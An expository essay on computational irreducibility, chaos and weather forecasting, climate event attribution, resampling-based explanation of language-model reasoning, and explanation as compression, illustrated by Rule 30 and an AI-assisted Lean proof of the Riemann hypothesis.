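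He is right that irreducibility alone doesn't make a system unpredictable in the ordinary sense. But he overstates his case when he says that results about growth apply only "toward the infinite time". A lower bound on computing time takes effect at some finite size, which may be large or small. He also writes that irreducibility disappears under coarse-graining however one defines it, and gives the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0 as an example. That reduction preserves almost nothing of the behaviour that made Rule 110 interesting, and nobody has found any coarse-graining for Rule 30.

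### When the lost details matter

A defender of Bedau can reply that even if good prediction is possible in principle, it may not be available. A system may have no useful coarse description, or the description may not cover what people want to know. Someone who knows that a lottery is fair can accurately predict how often each number will come up over many years, but not the next draw, which is what a ticket holder wants to know.

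Rule 30 with a random start shows the same contrast. A forecaster who knows the fairness theorem can predict the proportion of black cells in a long stretch almost perfectly. For a single cell, the same forecaster can only give each colour a probability of 50%. That earns a Brier score of 0.5, the same as someone who knew nothing about Rule 30 would get by giving the same odds. How predictable a system is therefore depends on the question being asked.

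For universal systems, the theorems behind irreducibility imply that any quickly predictable coarse description must lose some important details. The hierarchy theorem rules out a quick digit test for Rule 110, and the same argument rules one out for any coarse description that still shows whether an encoded program has answered yes or no. A coarse description that has a quick digit test must therefore hide the answers to some of the computations Rule 110 can perform. Anyone who needs those answers can't use the description as a substitute for running the system.

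Israeli and Goldenfeld thought the choice of description is partly subjective and depends partly on the system. The system's rule determines which coarse-grainings are valid, and people choose among them according to their interests. That makes sense when several are valid, but it doesn't help when none of them answers the question.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram (2024) argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that every irreducible system has infinitely many *pockets of computational reducibility*, which are aspects of its behaviour that take limited computation to work out. In his view, science remains possible because it mostly consists of finding these pockets and working within them.

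Having infinitely many pockets of reducibility doesn't ensure that any of them is useful. The repeating diagonals of Rule 30 supply infinitely many, but Nersissian notes that his results about them do not determine the long-run behaviour of the centre column. Wolfram acknowledges that it isn't clear how significant the pockets will be for things people care about.

He also tested whether neural networks could find them. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. Given the top half of each pattern, it predicted the rest. It did well where the pattern was simple, but elsewhere it was only roughly right, and small errors grew as the pattern continued. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off. In another test, a small network compressed images of an automaton's behaviour into two numbers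 and reconstructed them, but the reconstructions were at best very approximate. A third network, given the starting positions and velocities of three bodies moving under gravity, predicted simple trajectories fairly well and complicated ones badly.

Wolfram interprets the failures as evidence of irreducibility, but the evidence is weak, because the networks were small and a different design or longer training might have done better. In the first experiment, applying the automaton's rule at every step was certain to give the right continuation, and the network didn't learn to do that accurately either. We therefore can't tell from its failure whether the automaton has no shortcut or the training didn't find one.

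Protein folding is a harder case for Wolfram's view, because neural networks predict the shapes of many proteins well. He suggests that they succeed partly because biologists want the right general shape rather than the position of every atom, and partly because the networks have found regularities that nobody knew about. In his examples, the predictions match experiments closely for simple structures but often less well for complicated ones. He also says that proteins in living things may share features that random chains of amino acids lack. If so, a network could predict natural proteins very well and still fail on random ones.

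## How do scientists explain a single event in a chaotic system?

Climate scientists often publish an explanation of a particular heatwave within days or weeks, even though nobody can forecast one months ahead. They use *event attribution*, which estimates how much a given cause changed the event's probability, without tracing the weather back to its exact starting state. The method suits systems whose details are unpredictable because of chaos, which is a different obstacle from irreducibility.

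### A chaotic system with a formula

Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and so on, and the sequence never settles into a cycle. Small differences in the starting number grow exponentially, so the rule is chaotic. It also has a formula. If we write x as sin²θ for some angle θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

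so each step only doubles the angle. The value after n steps is therefore

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀).

Since sin² repeats every half turn, dropping whole half turns doesn't change its value. The angle, measured in half turns, therefore follows Wolfram's doubling rule, and each step removes one more binary digit of the starting angle.

Someone who knows the starting value exactly can use the formula to replace a thousand rounds of multiplication with a single calculation, although either method has to carry about a thousand binary digits to give a meaningful answer. Rule 30 has the opposite problem, because its start is known exactly but no shortcut is known. A system can have both problems, as the weather may, but meteorologists have mostly studied the effect of imperfect measurements.

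### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave an argument for chaos in the atmosphere that needs very little meteorology. The atmosphere's state stays within bounds, so it eventually comes close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the weather would then follow nearly the same course again, and keep repeating itself. Apart from regular cycles such as the seasons, it doesn't appear to repeat, so small differences must grow. Lorenz proved the result for a broad class of equations and found the behaviour in a system of just three that he had simplified from a model of convection.

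This argument shows that forecasting has a limit, but not whether that limit is a week or a year. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The committee had three computer models of the atmosphere. Errors didn't grow at all in one, doubled every ten days in another, and doubled every five days in the third. The committee accepted the five-day figure. By the time of Lorenz (1975), most large models gave a doubling time of two to four days.

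Lorenz gave an example in which errors double every four days. An error of 1°C in today's temperature would grow to a tolerable 4°C after eight days and to 32°C after twenty, although real forecast errors stop growing once the forecast is no better than a guess. On this account, better instruments always help, because halving the initial error extends the forecast by four days.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, was more pessimistic, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to larger scales. If, for example, errors took eight days to spread from the second-largest scale to the largest, and each step between smaller scales took half as long as the step above it, errors would reach the largest scale within sixteen days, however small the scale at which they began. Lorenz estimated that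 forecasts could extend about an hour ahead for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Those figures depended on a very simplified model, which left out friction and some of the main processes that create storms. When Lorenz changed its assumptions about the energy at different scales in 1984, the horizon for systems roughly 1,000 km across rose from about one day to four.

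### What AI weather models add

AI weather models have reopened the question. These neural networks learn from about forty years of reconstructed weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead. They forecast many days ahead by using each prediction as the next input, and on common measures they beat the best physics-based models with a tiny fraction of the computation.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to look for better starting states. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the starting state slightly and tried again. From the adjusted starting states, GraphCast's forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a conventional standard, and detectably better than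 chance for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the outcome. They show that GraphCast has starting states from which it follows the real weather for a month. Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation is that the real atmosphere's large-scale patterns are at least that predictable. But the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. They cut GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, while the same starting states cut the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. The experiment weakens the case for a strict two-week limit but doesn't show that better measurements could extend forecasts beyond it.

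AI models also seem to be less sensitive to tiny disturbances than the atmosphere is. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In the version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours at a time, small errors grow slowly and forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. In the version that advances it one hour at a time, the smallest errors grow explosively, which is closer to what physics-based models predict, and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

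The one-hour version also takes 24 steps for each day, and every step adds error, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. Hassanzadeh and colleagues have better evidence from a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that were given all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks that were given only the slow ones at longer intervals. Leaving out detail improved the forecasts, even though it made the networks less faithful to the system.

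*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in four newer AI models that generate a range of possible forecasts, though the tests used only one starting date. The weakness matters because explaining an event involves asking what would have happened if something had been different, and a model that forecasts accurately can still get that wrong.

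### From one event to a probability

An everyday test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. In a chaotic system, almost everything passes this test. If someone in 1950 had opened a window that stayed shut, the weather of August 2003 would probably have been different in detail, and that month's European heatwave might not have occurred. The heatwave also might not have occurred without a century of greenhouse gas emissions, so the test doesn't distinguish the emissions from the shut window.

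Opening a window changes which summers are hot but not how probable a hot summer is, whereas emissions make hot summers more probable. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) applied this idea in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. They called it an "ill-posed question" whether human influence had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such event might have happened by chance in an unmodified climate (passage reproduced in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave*, 2004). The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, likewise held that scientists couldn't attribute an individual event to an outside influence but might be able to attribute a change in its probability.

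The standard method has four steps.

1. Define the event, usually as a temperature or rainfall total above some threshold, in a given region and over a given period.
2. Simulate the climate many times with the cause present, and find the proportion of runs in which the event occurs. Call this p₁.
3. Do the same with the cause removed, and call the proportion p₀.
4. Report the *risk ratio*, p₁/p₀, and the *fraction of attributable risk*, 1 − p₀/p₁.

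Suppose the event is a July with an average temperature above 25°C. Scientists run a climate model 2,000 times with today's greenhouse gases and 2,000 times with those of 1850. July is that hot in 60 runs of the first set and 15 of the second, so its probability is 3% with today's gases (p₁) and 0.75% with those of 1850 (p₀). The risk ratio is therefore 4 and the fraction of attributable risk is 75%, which means that three quarters of the present risk of such a July comes from the added gases.

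Chaos is useful here because a tiny change to the starting state gives each run different weather, so the runs sample what a given climate can produce. But the method needs many runs. Even with 2,000 in each set, chance alone leaves the risk ratio uncertain, anywhere between about 2.3 and 7. With 100 in each, we would expect three hot Julys in one set and one or none in the other, which is too few to conclude much.

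### Heatwaves in Europe, North America and Australia

Stott and colleagues defined their event as a summer in which the average temperature over a large part of Europe exceeded a threshold that only 2003 had passed since records began in 1851. They concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The Encyclopedia of the Environment gives a central estimate of 4 for the risk ratio (range 2 to 10), which corresponds to an attributable fraction of 75% (range 50% to 90%).

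The heatwave in the Pacific Northwest in June 2021 was harder to analyse. Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, more than four degrees above Canada's previous record. World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists that specialises in rapid studies, estimated that such heat would occur about once in a thousand years in the climate of 2021, and would be at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. But the temperatures were so far above earlier ones that a statistical curve fitted to previous years gave them zero probability, even in the present climate. The group had to assume that the heatwave belonged to the same distribution as earlier ones and include it in the fit. Its estimate of the event's rarity was therefore very uncertain, although it was clear that warming had made such heat more likely.

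A more ordinary case is the heatwave in south-eastern Australia in January 2026. World Weather Attribution found that climate change had made it five times more likely and 1.6°C hotter, as reported in Down To Earth's *Australia’s January heatwave was ‘five times more likely’ due to climate change*. That risk ratio of 5 means an attributable fraction of 80%. The heatwave occurred during La Niña, a phase of the Pacific Ocean that tends to cool Australia.

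### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010 western Russia was more than 5°C hotter than normal. The following year, two groups published seemingly opposite explanations. Randall Dole and colleagues described the heatwave as "mainly natural in origin". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou calculated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without recent warming, and said their result contradicted Dole's.

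Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) argued in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that both groups could be right. They used a climate model that volunteers ran on their home computers, with 1,600 runs representing the 1960s and 1,200 representing the 2000s. Heat as extreme as that of 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs. The risk had tripled, so two thirds of the risk in the 2000s was attributable to the warming between those decades.

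In the same runs, a once-in-33-years heatwave was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. The 2010 heatwave was more than 5°C above normal, so warming accounted for only a small part of its size, and natural variation for the rest. Dole's group had tried to explain the heatwave's size, whereas Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked why a record was so likely.

A contribution of 1°C out of 5°C can triple the risk of an extreme event because such events lie in the thin tail of a distribution, where a small shift in the average greatly changes their probability. If July temperatures follow a bell curve, raising the average by half a standard deviation turns a once-in-100-years July into a once-in-30-years one.

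Otto and colleagues presented their figures as an illustration. Their model ran about 3°C too hot, so they subtracted the difference and rescaled the spread of the results to match observations. They also compared two decades rather than worlds with and without emissions, so linking the warming to human activity requires a further step. None of this affects their logical point, which applies well beyond climate. Asking how much of an event a cause produced can give a very different answer from asking how much more likely the cause made it.

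Dole's group had also looked for advance warning of the heatwave and found none beyond the general warming trend. Otto and colleagues treated predictability as another separate question. Someone who knows exactly why an event has a 3% chance in any given year, rather than 1%, will still be surprised when it happens.

### Taking the weather pattern as given

The Russian heat came from a *blocking high*, an area of high pressure that stays in place for weeks and keeps out cooler air. Climate models simulate warming more reliably than changes in such patterns. In 2015 Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd therefore proposed taking the pattern as given and asking how warming altered its effects. Shepherd developed this into the *storyline* approach, which follows the chain of physical causes in one event instead of estimating the probability of a class of events.

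A simplified calculation shows how the two approaches are related. If the heat occurs only when the weather pattern does, its probability is the probability of the pattern multiplied by the probability of the heat given the pattern. Suppose warming makes the heat four times more likely when a blocking high is present, but makes blocking highs half as common. The overall risk ratio is 4 × ½ = 2. A storyline study would find the effect of warming when a blocking high is present, which physicists understand well, but would leave open the less certain change in how often blocking highs occur.

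Scientists can also hold the pattern fixed by finding similar ones in past weather. *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave*, from the French climate laboratory LSCE, describes a study that compared similar large-scale patterns from 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. Differences in temperature between the two sets indicate the effect of the warmer climate.

However, a storyline can be misleading about overall risk. If blocking highs in the example became eight times rarer, the total risk would halve, even though each one brought worse heat. A storyline can help explain why this heatwave was so severe, but a planner who needs to know how many heatwaves to expect also needs to know how often blocking highs occur.

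### Necessary and sufficient causes

Alexis Hannart, Judea Pearl and colleagues connected event attribution to a general theory of causation in 2016. A cause is *necessary* for an event if the event would not have happened without it, and *sufficient* if adding the cause would have been enough to bring the event about. Given certain assumptions, the probabilities of each are:

- probability of necessary causation = 1 − p₀/p₁
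- probability of sufficient causation = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

The probability of necessary causation is the fraction of attributable risk. In the example with 60 and 15 hot Julys, it is 75%, while the probability of sufficient causation is only 1 − 0.97/0.9925, or about 2%. The added gases were probably needed for the hot July, but adding them to a July that wasn't hot would rarely have made it hot. For a more broadly defined event, the probability of sufficient causation can be the higher of the two. If warming raises the chance of an above-average July from 50% to 90%, the probability of necessary causation is 44% and that of sufficient causation is 80%.

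One of the assumptions is that warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have happened. This can't be literally true in a chaotic atmosphere, because a world without emissions would have had heatwaves in different years. Without the assumption, 1 − p₀/p₁ is only the minimum probability of necessary causation, and the true figure could be far higher. If the weather in the two worlds is unrelated, the chance that the cooler world would not have had a hot July that year is 1 − p₀, or over 99%.

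But the open window would do almost as well by that standard, because rerunning the present climate with the window open would avoid a hot July in that year 97% of the time. The fraction of attributable risk is more useful because it is zero for the window.

### Criticisms

Every risk ratio depends on the accuracy of the simulations or statistics behind it, and different methods can disagree widely. Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* reports that, across all the datasets used, night-time temperatures as high as those of 2026 would have been essentially impossible without human-caused warming. In the climate model simulations, warming made such heatwaves 3 to 7 times more likely. Both findings indicate that warming made the heat more likely, but a court assigning damages would find it hard to choose between them.

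The result also depends on how scientists define the event. The comparison below applies the same warming, a shift of half a standard deviation on a bell curve, to different thresholds.

| Threshold above the old average | Chance before | Chance after | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 15 | 2.9 | 66% |
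| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 161 | 4.6 | 78% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 | 86% |

All four rows are correct, but someone could choose the last for an impressive number or the first for a modest one. They could also influence the number through their choice of region and duration. Otto and colleagues noted that people had chosen western Russia only after the heatwave. The region covers less than 1% of the world's land, so an event that occurs there once in 250 years could be expected somewhere in the world every few years.

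News reports are often unclear about which climate an extreme event is being compared with. World Weather Attribution studied the June 2026 heatwave in western Europe. According to ClimaMeter (2026), a project that analyses extreme weather, the group concluded that such heat would have been "virtually impossible" in 1976, and that such hot nights were over a hundred times more likely than in 2003. Fortune (2026) reported that the heat was 200 times more likely than twenty years earlier. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026) said it would have been virtually impossible without human-caused climate change. The climate had already warmed by 1976, so a comparison with that year differs from a comparison with a world without emissions.

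Critics also object to how scientists select events. Climate change had made 17 of the 22 events from 2025 that World Weather Attribution studied in depth more likely or more severe, according to Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025* (2025). That 77% share is a poor guide to extreme weather as a whole, because rapid studies concentrate on events that do great harm and leave out events that didn't happen, such as a cold spell that failed to arrive. This selection doesn't necessarily bias the estimate for any single event.

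### Rerunning an AI system

Event attribution needs a simulator that people have reason to trust, a clear description of the world without the cause, and enough runs to estimate small probabilities. The first requirement is much easier to meet for a language model's answer than for the weather, because anyone with a copy of the model can rerun the system itself rather than a simulation of it. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so repeated runs from the same starting text give a range of outcomes.

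*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies this idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To measure the importance of a sentence, the researchers cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model continue many times. They keep the continuations in which the next sentence has a different meaning, and compare the final answers with those the model gives with the original sentence in place. Suppose the model answers "yes" in 80 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 20 of 100 without it. The risk ratio is 4, as in the example of the hot Julys. The researchers instead measure how much the two full distributions of answers differ, which also works when there are many possible answers. They found that sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

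It is harder to define what it means for a cause to be absent. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model often restores a deleted idea a few sentences later. Simply deleting the idea then makes it look unimportant, even though the model relied on it so heavily that it kept coming back. The researchers therefore also measure the effect of an idea's complete absence, using runs in which it never reappears. But when an idea usually returns, the runs without it may be unusual in other ways that also affect the answer.

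If someone switches off the model's random choice of words, every rerun should give the same answer. An investigator then has to vary the input and decide which variations count as the same situation, which is again the problem of event definition. "Why did the model refuse this request?" may have one answer if the investigator varies the wording of the request and another if the investigator varies its subject.

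Explaining rare outputs takes a lot of computation. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, an investigator needs about 25 million runs to see it 25 times. Climate scientists can estimate the chance of very rare temperatures by extending a curve fitted to less extreme ones, but most written answers can't be placed on an obvious scale like temperature.

Rerunning the model is also not enough when it has acted in the world. An AI agent may have read web pages that have since changed, or exchanged messages with people who can't repeat the conversation as if for the first time. The investigator then has to simulate those surroundings, and must show that the simulation responds as the real ones would have. (A market crash that involved thousands of agents would pose the same problem on a much larger scale.)

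Even when resampling works perfectly, it only identifies which parts of the text changed the probability of an answer. It doesn't show how the network turned that text into the answer. Climate scientists can use physics to explain the equivalent step, since they know how greenhouse gases trap heat and how dry soil makes a heatwave worse. For a neural network, researchers have to work out the mechanism separately.

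## Must an explanation be shorter than what it explains?

The colour of the centre cell in row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 results from about a trillion cell updates. Philosophers disagree about whether a record of those updates explains the colour. Some hold that explaining something means deriving a lot from a little, so a record as long as the process doesn't count as an explanation. Others hold that an explanation must give the right kind of information, however long it is. Mathematicians faced the same problem in November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of code that nobody had read.

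### Explaining as compressing

Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science improves understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. His main example was the theory that a gas consists of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics. Physicists had one law for how a gas's pressure depends on its volume and another for how fast gases pass through small holes. Both follow from the molecular theory, so one assumption replaces two.

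Counting assumptions is hard because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Philip Kitcher showed that Friedman's attempt to prevent this failed, and in 1981 he proposed counting patterns of argument instead. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For example, "Add up the forces on a body, divide by its mass to get its acceleration, and work out its path" is a single pattern that covers pendulums, planets and cannonballs. For Kitcher, an argument explains if it belongs to the set of arguments that yields the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns.

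By this standard, Rule 30 is explained about as well as anything could be. One pattern (look at the three cells above, apply the rule, repeat) gives the colour of every cell, starting from a single black one. The trillion-step record follows this pattern throughout, so Kitcher would apparently have to accept it as an explanation of the centre cell's colour. On his account, explanations are better when they use fewer patterns, but the arguments built from those patterns can be any length.

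Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, similarly treats a scientific theory as a program that computes the observations, and says it explains them only if it is shorter than they are. His slogan is "comprehension is compression". He traces the idea to Gottfried Leibniz, who noted in 1686 that any set of ink spots scattered on a page will fit some formula. A formula therefore explains the spots only if it is simpler than a list of them.

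Rule 30 is a problem for the slogan that comprehension is compression. Its short code compresses the centre column enormously, but someone who has the code still can't say whether the column ever repeats, or why a particular cell has its colour. If the slogan were right, that person would already comprehend the column about as well as anyone could.

Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) proposes, roughly, that one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. With pencil and paper, someone who knows the digit test for Rule 90 can find the colour of a cell in row 1,000,000, while someone who knows Rule 30 will give up after a few dozen rows. Wilkenfeld's account therefore implies that we understand Rule 90 better, which seems right. The two rules are equally short, at eight binary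 digits each, so the difference comes from how much useful information people can generate from them.

### Explaining without compressing

James Woodward's definition of explanation doesn't mention length. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that an explanation tells us how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened to change something else. For example, the centre cell of row 4 in Rule 30 is black, and the three cells above it are white, black and black. If someone had made the left one black, the centre cell would have been white. Changing only one of the other two would have made no difference, but changing both would have turned the centre cell white. In Woodward's sense, these facts explain the centre cell's colour.

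A printed record of one run answers few questions about how row 1,000,000 would differ if the run had started differently. Rerunning the rule from the altered start answers all of them, with about a trillion updates each. On Woodward's account, a working simulation therefore explains much more than a record of its output.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a full causal account and removes whatever made no difference. If a rock breaks a window, the explanation should say only that the rock was heavy enough, because its exact weight made no difference. For the cell in row 4, we can say that the left cell above was white and at least one of the other two was black. Strevens's explanations are usually shorter than the full account, but only because they omit irrelevant detail.

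By a rough estimate, removing irrelevant cells one by one still leaves more than a hundred billion of the trillion updates for row 1,000,000. Half of the updates drop out because influence spreads by only one cell per row, and these cells are too far to the side to affect the centre cell in time. The OR in the rule removes more, since when one of its inputs is black, the other doesn't matter. But because of the XOR, every relevant cell has a relevant upper-left neighbour, and the rightmost relevant cell always needs at least one more cell above it. The number of relevant cells therefore grows by at least one with each row we go back. Removing irrelevant cells in bulk would require a regularity that nobody has found.

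In 1999 Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, replaced the demand for brevity with a demand for simulation: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." A standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households of two groups live on a grid and a household moves if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. Sharply divided districts form even though no household wanted them. Epstein considered growing a pattern necessary but not sufficient for explaining it, because different rules can grow the same pattern and researchers still have to check which rules people follow. Bedau, whose definition of weak emergence relies on simulation, argued that when no shorter derivation exists, tracing the steps is the explanation.

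The rule in Rule 30 is known for certain, so a simulation meets Epstein's extra condition, but it can still fail to explain the pattern. A simulation of a billion rows will show the cells next to the right-hand edge alternating a billion times, but not that they must keep alternating, or why. The short argument from the edge cell shows both. So growing a pattern can't be all there is to explaining it when a shorter argument exists. Bedau's view is more plausible when there is no shorter argument, but someone has to show that there isn't one.

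### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Chaitin treated an explanation as a short program that outputs the data. In the early 1970s, he proved that it is generally impossible to prove that no shorter explanation exists. His theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. For every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system can't prove, of any particular object, that its shortest description is longer than L bits. Chaitin's proof uses a program that searches for such proofs.

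1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in the system, shortest first. It stops at the first proof that some particular string has no description of L bits or fewer, and prints that string.
2. Work out the program's length. It has to contain the axioms, the rules and the number L. Suppose everything except L takes 10,000 bits, and let L be 20,000, which is 15 digits in binary. The program is then 10,015 bits long.
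3. Suppose the search succeeds. The program prints the string, so the string has a description of 10,015 bits.
4. The system has now proved something false, namely that the string has no description of 20,000 bits or fewer. By going through the program's run step by step, it could also prove the opposite. A consistent system can't prove both, so the search never succeeds.

The same argument works for every larger L, because L grows much faster than the number of digits needed to write it. The argument resembles the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words". That phrase seems to name the number in only eleven words.

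For the standard axioms of set theory, the limit L is probably only a few kilobytes. Stefan O'Rear designed a 748-state Turing machine that searches all the consequences of those axioms for a contradiction, and its table of instructions fits in about two kilobytes. Chaitin's search program need not be much longer. Nearly all million-bit strings are incompressible, but nobody can prove from those axioms that any particular one is.

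Anyone who finds a short description of an object can prove that one exists by running it. This can refute a claim that the object has no description shorter than a given length, but such a claim can't be proved if that length is more than a few kilobytes. Stronger axioms raise this limit, but only by about the number of bits it takes to state them.

Chaitin's theorem covers descriptions that reproduce an object exactly, however long they take to run. If the running time is limited, a finite search can in principle determine whether a short description exists, by running every short program for the permitted number of steps. Bedau's claim that a pattern has no derivation much shorter than a simulation is also about the number of steps, so Chaitin's theorem doesn't make it unprovable. The claim remains unproved for Rule 30 because lower bounds on computation are hard to find.

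### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. It states that every point where the function equals zero, apart from one well-understood series, lies on one vertical line, the *critical line*. If so, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far off. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

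On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the release as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. No paper came with it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

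Alpöge said that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke, and gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Either would be far too long for anyone to read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

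Mathematicians can outline the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of that estimate.

- The estimate puts a ceiling on certain weighted sums over primes. The ceiling is only slightly higher than √x, and it holds throughout ranges that begin as far out as one likes.
- A zero to the right of the critical line would add a wave to these sums that grows faster than the ceiling. Because the wave swings both up and down, a limit from above is enough to exclude it.
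- The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

The estimate is the difficult part. It uses a chain of about √x *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to a trillion, the chain would be about a million lifts long.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, but almost all the rest consisted of tools that it depended on.

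On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems, produced with colleagues and Claude. It has about 76,000 lines of code, a cut of 99.56%. Rubinstein ran it through six checking programs, and all accepted it. The volunteers had done roughly what Strevens recommends, which is to take one account and remove what makes no difference. Nearly everything in the proof did make a difference, so the large reduction came from rewriting it rather than trimming it.

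The 76,000 lines include only what the proof adds to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. By Jay's comparison, the original proof was seven times the size of Mathlib, which would make the library about 2.5 million lines long. The length of a proof always depends on what is already assumed. In Kolmogorov complexity, switching languages adds at most a fixed length, which usually matters little, but here the corresponding addition could be much longer than the proof. Similarly, an argument that takes ten pages for a specialist may take a thousand for a student.

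Mathematicians had already found much simpler proofs of an earlier result about the zeta function soon after its discovery. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that more than two thirds of the function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly over five twelfths. Within weeks, Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, replaced the technically intricate argument's matrix framework with a single inequality, which allowed him to apply a known theorem about the spacing of zeros directly. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then derived the bound from two papers about 25 years old and asked whether somebody could have combined them at the time.

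The length of the first proof is therefore only an upper limit on how long a proof has to be. Anyone who had concluded on 20 November that the Riemann hypothesis needs millions of lines would have been proved wrong within five days. The figure of 76,000 may also be temporary. According to Landymore, Alpöge bet that most of the original was unnecessary.

Some statements have only long proofs. One example, based on an idea of Kurt Gödel's, is "This statement has no proof of fewer than a million lines." A proof that short would make the statement false, so a consistent system has none. The statement is therefore true, and the system can prove it by checking every shorter text, which takes far more than a million lines. But this example was designed only to be hard to prove, like the artificial problems in the time hierarchy theorem.

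Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a theorem like Riemann's has no short proof. A computer could in principle check every text of 1,000 lines, because there are finitely many. But with 50 characters to a line and 100 possible characters, there are 10^100,000 of them, so in practice people can only keep looking for shorter proofs.

### Shorter but no clearer

Sernau released two editions of the rewritten proof. The compact one has 76,000 lines of code, while the one meant for people to read has about 300,000 and comes with extensive notes. Shortening the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 probably made it easier to follow, but the compact edition was shortened further for a different purpose.

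Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of several AI models, also became longer as it explained more. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages. The second, a day later, had 265, partly because it worked through the simplest case in full. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

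Compression alone can go much further and explain nothing. The search program from Chaitin's argument could look for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis instead. It would need only the axioms, the rules and the statement of the theorem, and it would eventually print the shortest proof. The program could be a far shorter description of that proof than the proof is. But no computer could finish the search, and someone who read the program would learn nothing about primes.

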